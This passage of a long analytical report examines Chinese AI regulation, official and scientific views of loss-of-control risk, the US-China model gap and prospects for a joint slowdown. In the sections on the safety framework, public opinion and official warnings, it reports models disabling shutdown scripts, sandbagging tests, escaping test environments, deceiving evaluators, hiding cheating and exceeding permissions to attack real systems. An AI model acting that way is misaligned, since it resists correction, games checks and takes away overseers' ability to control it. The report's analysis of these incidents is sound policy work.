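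Madeline Carr is more positive about the existing system. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (2026), she compares it with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. She writes that China's assessments and filings perform some of the same functions, though they are not identical. Both require someone to examine a model and report on it. But an evaluator inside a company could see a dangerous model months before release, while the Chinese assessment takes place shortly before release and tests mainly for political and social harms. Carr also cites the Chinese government's AI safety framework of September 2026, which covers loss of control but is voluntary.

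The gap is weak evidence that Chinese officials are indifferent to catastrophe. They exempted research in 2023, when they were worried about falling behind ChatGPT, and critics of the draft were concerned about the burden of compliance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that existing measures mostly target harmful content and security problems, but describes them as a useful precedent. China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, and it has guidelines for responding to emergencies involving generative AI. Officials could extend these to frontier models without building a new system.

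In March 2026, several ministries issued rules on ethics review that do apply to research. According to a brief summary by Latham & Watkins, any organisation whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee to review that work, and some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need a review by outside experts. A laboratory that used AI to design its next model might well need an ethics review, but its own committee would normally carry it out.

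## How Chinese officials, scientists and the public see catastrophic AI risk

China's binding rules contain little about catastrophe, but Chinese officials now mention it fairly often. The risks people describe depend heavily on who is speaking. The security minister writes about rumours and spies, while some of the country's best-known computer scientists have worried for years about AI escaping human control. Foreign writers who say "China thinks" something are usually attributing one of these views to the whole country.

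### Xi Jinping on human control

For years, senior Party leaders repeated that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The Carnegie Endowment concluded from the context that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, rather than the technical safety of the systems.

Xi's statements have since become more specific. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China needed systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. But in his best-known instruction from that session, which officials still quote, he put innovation, industry and applications first and better regulation second. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference for the first time. According to People's Daily, he asked there how people should get along with machines that have begun to think, and how to guarantee safety once algorithms take part in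 decisions.

He also told the authorities to watch both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times. The AI safety framework that the standards committee TC260 published two months later defines derivative risks as those that AI creates for society as a whole, including the risk that it escapes human control.

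Xi returned to the subject on a state visit to Washington in September. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, quotes him saying that AI "must be kept under human control" and reports that he called for joint work against misuse. "Under human control" is harder than "controllable" to read as a demand for Chinese chips, because it concerns people and machines. But it could cover both a hostile superintelligence and a badly supervised warehouse robot.

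### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for China's intelligence services and secret police. His essay of 13 September 2026 appeared in the CAC's own journal. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, summarises the six risks that Chen lists, and the Chinese text adds detail. In Chen's order, they are:

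1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
2. Cyberattacks. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he does not accuse anyone of using them against China.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign spies use AI to gather data, and Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign chatbots.
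4. Foreign monopoly. Certain countries use export controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. Strain on government. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions leave it unclear who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
6. Warfare. Armies that use AI to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative.

None of these headings is loss of control. Most concern people using AI against China, and AI with its own aims hardly figures in them. A spy chief might be expected to focus on such threats, and an American one might well write a similar list, so the essay is a poor guide to views in the rest of the Chinese government.

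Chen also spends much of the essay on the benefits of AI. In the English translation by Cowhig (2026), he calls AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers and describes innovation as the primary driving force, with security as the "baseline requirement". He does not present the six risks as reasons to slow down.

### Three versions of the safety framework

The fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law, and the third is also non-binding. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") lists research institutes, companies and a CAC technical centre among the third version's contributors.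 The framework is therefore closer to a consensus of experts and regulators than to a statement by the leadership.

The table draws on The Straits Times for the first two versions, Carnegie Endowment (2025) for the 2025 additions, and the official text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), for the third version.

| Version | What it contains on loss of control | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
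| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. Preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Effects on jobs, misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a scheme for grading risks |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and some models have evaded human control in tests | A risk management framework for AI agents |

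The main change in 2026 is that the drafters no longer treat the problem as purely hypothetical. In a box on unintended behaviour, they cite industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems. In the preface, they write that people need to watch whether AI's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. They also call for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks.

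But the same drafters describe promoting innovation as the first priority. They list invented facts first among model risks and disobedient behaviour fourth, though the list is a classification and its order may not be a ranking. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the Party's focus on "information content risks" remained unwavering in the 2025 version.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. Chinese authors generally use the phrase for any failure to meet whatever standard of control they have in mind. In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software flaws. That term would presumably cover an agent that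 deletes the wrong files. The 2024 framework describes a very different risk, AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power, so counting uses of the phrase would mix the two.

Other official and semi-official writers differ on how urgent the larger danger is. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the 2025 principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The CAC-linked report of September 2026 that Samm Sacks cites covers catastrophic loss of control, and the November Qiushi article warns of threats to human survival. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking may be closer to the usual view among officials than these warnings are,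 since it would explain why they keep mentioning the danger but have done so little about it.

### Scientists and their safety association

Chinese scientists raised the subject of catastrophic AI risk well before the government did. The Carnegie Endowment treats a paper and lectures by the computer scientist Gao Wen as an early sign that some of China's most influential researchers were thinking about such risks. It sees the ethical norms for AI issued by an expert committee of the science ministry in September 2021 as the first hint of these concerns in policy.

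Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia uses "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models and for narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering, so a paper on biased loan software should not count. The count rose nearly 60 per cent in ten months, but comparing two single months is sensitive to things like conference deadlines. The count also does not measure the papers' quality or show whether any company used the results. Most of the research groups are at universities, and EconoTimes found no figures for how much money reaches independent researchers.

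The scientists' main institutional achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders launched it in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit and called it China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its history through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

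A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic AI risk in the late 2010s. In 2023, prominent Chinese figures attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and some signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This made the subject more respectable in China. When Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes, well-connected Chinese experts saw the need for a Chinese counterpart that could talk to them. The resulting body's leading figures include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

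CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research group under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leaders' claim that the government supports it is credible, but its exact status is unclear. As of mid-2025, it did not test advanced models itself, which is the main function of its British and American counterparts. Several of its members do run tests, including some that check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes hard to judge.

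The association has given the scientists a more prominent platform. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned at the session about the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction. Singer and colleagues thought a recent speech by Xi suggested that the association might be influencing the leadership, but they wrote that its international work had not yet led to substantial safety policy in China.

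### What companies publish

Chinese companies have a poor record of publishing safety tests. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results:

- For 31 models (3.6 per cent), it found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model.
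- For nine of them (1.1 per cent of the total), the result was available at or before launch.
- For 813, it found no safety disclosure at all.

These figures measure what companies have published, and companies have tested more models in private, at least for the security assessments that regulators require. The 857 releases must also include many minor ones, which nobody would expect to come with a full safety report. But even together, these points don't easily explain why companies published only nine results at launch in more than five years.

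Voluntary promises have not helped much so far. Some Chinese companies signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere also complied unevenly. A second round of the December 2024 domestic pledge, held under CnAISDA in 2025, put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it. The best counterexample is the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which worked with Concordia and published a plan for reducing frontier risks and results from its own tests.

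Outside events may change this. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. By December, Thorbecke (2026) judged in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

### Public opinion

Surveys show that the Chinese public is unusually optimistic about AI. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 83 per cent agreed, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos polls people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole.

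The question is also about products. Someone can like a translation app and still think that a superintelligence might kill everyone, so the 83 per cent doesn't measure how many Chinese people dismiss the risk of catastrophe. Chen wrote that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and most of them probably know AI as something that answers questions or edits pictures.

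But they do hear about loss of control. On 27 September, Shangyou News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("As AI 'oversteps', how can countries guard the boundary together?") carried a state television report on July's break-in at Hugging Face. The report described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, all without human instruction. It also repeated a United Nations panel's phrase, the "risk of losing human control".

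### Whether the official warnings are sincere

Sceptics suspect that Chinese talk of catastrophe is mostly for foreigners. Their best example is CnAISDA, whose main job is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues think its experts are genuinely worried, but conclude that the government backs it primarily to gain a place in international discussions. Chen, who was writing for Chinese officials, left out extinction.

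Similar warnings also appear in Chinese publications that foreigners seldom read, which is evidence against the suspicion. In October a newspaper of Xinhua, the state news agency, printed an article by Hu Naying, who works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank. The article is online as Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A warning about AI overstepping its limits"). Hu reports that the academy reproduced some of the behaviour described abroad, and that under certain test conditions some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. Hu adds that such incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, let alone conscious.

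Much of the article is practical advice to Chinese developers and regulators that would do little to impress a foreign diplomat. Hu wants independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, new tests whenever a model gains tools or permissions, and human confirmation before an agent handles money or production equipment. Hu warns that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for cutting off its network access, and admits that China's methods for testing models during development and monitoring them after release still need work.

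One weakness of the domestic evidence is that most of the failures Chinese media describe in detail are American, and Beijing risks nothing by reporting a rival's accident. State television stressed that the July incident happened in the United States. Hu and the TC260 drafters describe misbehaving models without naming a Chinese one. Official publicity about a dangerous incident involving a Chinese model, such as Kimi K3's escape in Britain, would be much stronger evidence.

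Budgets and staffing would be even better evidence, but little about them is public. Standards work gives a partial view. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab chairs a group on AI safety standards, with vice-chairs from the industry ministry's think tank, a police research institute, the national cyber emergency centre and an information security testing centre. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's 2026 priorities included agent safety and guardrails, as well as companion chatbots and data protection. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 did not explicitly address frontier risks.

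The state has assigned some capable people to catastrophic AI risk, but they work mostly on nearer-term problems. The officials and scientists who write these documents seem to believe the danger is real. Their superiors have allowed them to study it but have not yet let concern about it interfere with growth.

### Culture or confidence in the off switch

Many people in China seem less frightened of AI than people in Silicon Valley. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article by Lily Kuo that ran in The Straits Times, offers two explanations. The cultural one is that Chinese tradition treats AI as part of nature and lacks the West's apocalyptic view of machines. The institutional one is that the state trusts its own power. If an AI went rogue, Kuo writes, Beijing could pull the plug, black out the internet and "haul in those responsible".

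The cultural explanation fits the evidence poorly. Tradition changes slowly, but official language about AI has changed a lot since 2021. Chinese scientists raised in that tradition signed a statement about extinction. Singer and colleagues found that ideas about AI safety had spread into China through international meetings and publications, which suggests that exposure to the arguments matters more than inherited beliefs about machines. Western culture doesn't determine Westerners' views either, since President Trump has dismissed the same warnings. Tradition may still affect how ordinary people respond to a frightening story, but the Ipsos question cannot test that.

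History may explain Chinese attitudes better than folklore does. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces them partly to the role of science and technology in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse. People who learned that backwardness nearly destroyed their country have a reason to fear falling behind, regardless of their views on robots. The essay also points to an authoritarian state's need for control, which supports part of the institutional explanation.

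That explanation fits the officials' proposals well. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable. Under the May guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's misbehaviour, and leave the final decision to the user. Hu wants operators to be able to stop a task, revoke its permissions and trace who was responsible. These proposals all assume that somebody will notice the problem in time and still be able to act.

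The TC260 drafters have given reasons to doubt that an off switch would work. They cite models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and note that nobody can repair every copy of an open-source model once people have downloaded it. Shutting off power in China also would not stop a copy running in Singapore or an American model that had escaped from its laboratory. Political leaders are therefore probably more confident in the off switch than their technical advisers are.

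Distrust of the people giving the warnings also matters. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* ("How China and the US can cooperate to prevent AI 'loss of control'"), a September commentary for the business newspaper Yicai, Zheng (2026) accepted that recent incidents had made the danger concrete enough to assess seriously. But he or she found it very odd that American companies warned about their models while racing to build stronger ones, and suspected they might be using safety to protect their lead. A reader could therefore take loss of control seriously and still see an American proposal to slow down as a trick.

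## How far behind China is, and how well specialists have judged it

Zheng's suspicion that American companies use safety to protect their lead makes sense only if they have a lead. Nearly everyone who tests models agrees that they do, but estimates published in 2026 put it at anywhere from a few weeks to eight months. Much of the disagreement arises because "behind" can refer to models, chips, money or factories.

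### What "behind" can mean

Evaluators usually measure China's lag in time. They find the best Chinese score on a test and look up when an American model first reached it. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the time since then the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's best American score. The two gaps are equal if China follows the American path at a constant distance, but they differ if either side speeds up. In July 2026 scaling01 used trend lines to estimate that Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, was about five months behind, and that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

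The choice of test matters just as much. The five-month figure comes from an index by the research institute Epoch AI, which estimates how hard each test is. But scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only a month and a half behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to short programming tasks and work by AI agents.

Developers also choose tests that make their models look good. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which CAISI had fixed before seeing any results. CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ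 − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Fitting these values to all the results puts every model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 12 times DeepSeek's.

The gap was largest on private tests, which developers could not have prepared their models for. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On a well-known public set of science questions, they scored 90 and 96 per cent. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public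 ones.

Percentages are the least helpful way to express the gap between the best American and Chinese models, because a small difference near the top of a scale can be a large one in practice. A model that gets 90 per cent of a set of science questions right makes two and a half times as many mistakes as one that gets 96 per cent. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported in April that the gap had shrunk to 2.7 per cent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

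The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. The Chinese total is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese capacity, but the true number could be less than half or more than double that estimate.

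Huawei is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, the fast memory that AI chips need, and will get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these differences mean Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

China leads on several other measures. The table combines Epoch AI's figures with Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. The row on open-weight models comes from a comparison described below.

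| Measure | Who leads | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Best released models, 2023 to 2025 | United States | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AI computing capacity since 2022 | United States | 72 per cent of the world total, against about 10 per cent |
| AI chip production in 2026 | United States | Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia |
| Private investment in AI | United States | $285.9 billion, against $12.4 billion |
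| AI revenue | United States | China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together |
| Best open-weight model | China | About 3 months |
| AI patents | China | 69.7 per cent of global filings |
| AI publications | China | 23.2 per cent of global output |
| New industrial robots | China | Nine times the American rate |

Talent is hard to place in such a table. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. This decline is a warning about the future, but it does not show which country has the better researchers today.

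### The gap in late 2026

The most recent comparison over time is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026). For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons across years, to when the open model's weights were published. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no open-weight model had beaten it in the meantime. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, so the date of the measurement matters. Moonshot had also offered the model to customers in October, before it published the weights, and counting to that day would give a shorter lag.

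Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures something narrower, the ability to carry out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. In July it found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI repeated the exercise with new networks for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

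| Chinese model | Evaluator | What the test covers | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields, including private tests | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | General ability | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | General ability | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
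| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Cyberattacks | Level with an American model of June 2026 |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. In their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. The best American models did so in about 20 cases.

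The gap also appears to have started growing again. On 8 December 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese models have all dropped out of the top ten: has the US-China AI gap widened again?") reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. That is a gap of 18 points, compared with 4 in January. But Artificial Analysis had made the index harder in late October, with more private questions and longer tasks. The entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?"), pointed out that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Much of the apparent change since January may therefore come from the new test, but the new test cannot explain why the gap then grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month.

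These results put the best public Chinese models between two and seven months behind in late 2026, with longer lags on harder and more private tests. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models since January at four months. None of these figures covers unreleased models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so the American frontier is further ahead than public models show. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have less reason to, because many of them win users by publishing weights.

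### How earlier judgements have held up

China specialists' own published estimates deserve the scrutiny they give to other people's, and the record is mixed.

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, scored countries' AI potential on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China got 17 points and the United States 33, and China was ahead only on data. This was a useful correction at the time, because four months earlier Eric Schmidt had predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and be better than the United States by 2025. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, so Schmidt was wrong on both dates and Ding was right about who was ahead.

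Ding's estimate that China had half the AI potential of the United States is harder to score, because it doesn't translate into a number of months. It now looks far too high for computing power, where the United States leads by about seven to one, and too low given what Chinese engineers did with the chips they had. China's advantage in data was based on its number of mobile-phone users, which turned out to matter little for language models trained largely on public text.

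The best-known specialist estimate came in June 2023, when Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* in Foreign Affairs. American technology executives were telling Congress that regulation would let China overtake the United States. The three replied that Chinese language models were two to three years behind, that American chip controls would hold them back further, and that censorship made chatbots harder to release. They concluded that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead.

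Their estimate of the gap was too long. The largest gap Epoch AI has found at any point since 2023 is 14 months. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on a combined scale where OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May, scored 95.5. By that comparison, China was seven months behind a year and a half after the essay. The estimate was understandable, since many Chinese models of early 2023 did resemble GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. But the age of the American model they resembled was a poor guide to how quickly China could catch up, and anyone who relied on the essay to argue that the United States had years to spare would have been wrong.

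Non-specialists made larger mistakes, both overestimating and underestimating China. In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that China had already won the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 months later. In May 2024 Schmidt, who had once expected China to catch up by 2020, said that the United States was two or three years ahead. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month, and DeepSeek matched it before the end of the year.

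The reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 was the largest public misjudgement. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January, and a week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Much of the alarm was about the figure of about $5.6 million for training DeepSeek V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek had explained in its paper that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. R1 was an impressive model, but DeepSeek had not overtaken anyone. Raschka's method puts R1 130 days behind, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was at its smallest around then.

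People who followed Chinese sources had a better chance of anticipating DeepSeek's R1. In November 2024 ChinaTalk published a translation of an interview in which Liang Wenfeng explained his research plans and said that chip controls, rather than money, were his main problem. Probably few of the investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because chips no longer seemed to matter had read it. But readers could not have predicted R1's performance from the interview.

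The cycle of alarm and correction repeated in July 2026. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Raschka counts a gap of 95 days for Kimi K3, and the results of tests by AISI and CAISI were even less favorable. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described Chinese executives as more cautious in January, when the gap on Artificial Analysis's index was only four points. By December, their caution looked justified.

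Forecasts from trend lines can also underestimate how fast Chinese labs will progress. scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, and rated Claude Fable 5 about equal to Mythos Preview. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by early November.

The specialists were right that the United States was ahead, which many louder commentators got wrong, but they underestimated how fast China would close the gap. Knowing Chinese helps analysts find a company early and understand what limits it, but measuring a model takes benchmarks, which people who read no Chinese can run just as well.

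### Distillation from American models

Toner, Xiao and Ding also explained why China was behind, and their explanation has held up better than their estimate. They compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. They thought these developers depended on reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so China would probably slow down if the leaders did.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Chinese developer sends a large number of questions to an American model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It can also use the American model to grade its own model's work. Either way, the Chinese model benefits from some of the expensive research that went into the American one.

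The gap in months is hard to interpret because benchmarks measure China's total capability without separating its sources. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes capability that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data from capability that comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and the use of American models in research. If a Chinese model is three months behind, China might be able to keep progressing on its own, or it might fall a year behind if it lost access to American models.

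Nobody outside the companies knows how large the American part is. Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation to Chinese laboratories, but that does not show how much the laboratories gained. Looking for indirect evidence, scaling01 found that from about autumn 2025 Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index rose faster than American ones, despite China's shortage of chips. Distillation could explain this, but it could also be that catching up is easier than leading, or that Chinese companies were training for the kinds of task in the index. Distillation is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because a model that only copied American ones would struggle to beat them, and Kimi K3 beat every American model at designing web pages.

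Late 2026 offers a rough test of the slipstream theory. Qi writes that American companies are now trying to stop their capabilities from spreading in this way, which forces Chinese developers to rely more on their own chips, data and methods. If the theory is right, the gap should widen, and it has since October. But American laboratories were also using AI to speed up their research in those months, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

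### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding thinks analysts should watch how widely a country spreads AI, rather than whether it leads at the frontier. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry. He argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads such a technology most widely, whereas the usual theory is that it goes to the country that invents the technology and dominates the new industries around it. He also argues that this spread takes decades. American factories, for example, needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

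Ding's historical cases support him fairly well. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American businesses made better use of computers. Ding thinks the winners succeeded because they trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, while their rivals often had equally brilliant scientists. But there are only a few such cases, and the countries differed in many other ways.

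When Ding applied the theory to China, he found a "diffusion deficit": the country ranked much higher for invention than for putting new technology to use. CSET, however, considers China ahead in spreading AI, and China's AI Plus policy aims to do what Ding recommends. China's use of robots supports CSET's view, while its AI companies' low revenue supports Ding's. Neither measure is very good, since many robots use little AI, and a factory that runs a free Chinese model adds nothing to anyone's AI revenue.

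Free and cheap models could be China's best route to wider use. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper alternatives. In July, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models could solve reliably. By December, Chinese models were no longer reliably cheaper. 虎嗅网 reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored higher.

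Ding's argument depends on new technology spreading slowly, but advanced AI might spread faster. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent may be able to help with its own adoption by rewriting a company's software, training its staff and adapting itself to their work. The country with the best AI could then also spread it fastest, and its lead at the frontier would matter much more than Ding's history suggests. There is some evidence of rapid adoption inside the AI companies. According to 虎嗅网, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in 2026. But Anthropic's staff know AI better than almost anyone and can do most of their work on a computer. A hospital or a steelworks must deal with regulators, old machinery and nervous managers, and better software will not remove those obstacles quickly.

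Faster adoption of AI would help China as well as the leader. If AI agents can install themselves, a Chinese manufacturer could download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier and put it to work almost at once. But running millions of agents takes a great many chips, so the shortage of computing power that has slowed China's model builders could eventually slow its factories too.

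## Whether China would agree to slow down

The third step of the argument Thompson hears, "China will not slow down", could mean that China would not slow down alone, that it would refuse a limit on both countries, or that it would cheat on a limit it had accepted. The first meaning alone is not enough to make the case against an American slowdown. If China would accept a joint limit and keep to it, America could slow down once it had the agreement.

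### Slowing down alone

There is almost no sign that China would slow down by itself. The official safety framework of September 2026 puts innovation first, and even the Qiushi article that warned of threats to human survival did not call for a pause. China is also behind, so pausing alone would lengthen the American lead and do little about the most capable models, which are American. The United States has not offered to pause alone either, so China's unwillingness to pause alone is weak evidence of how it would treat a joint limit.

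Beijing accepted slower progress for a different reason when it limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect its own chipmakers. On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese orders for the chip were scarce and that China's chipmakers were probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So China's leaders will give up some speed to become independent of American suppliers, but nobody has yet seen them slow down by a comparable amount for safety.

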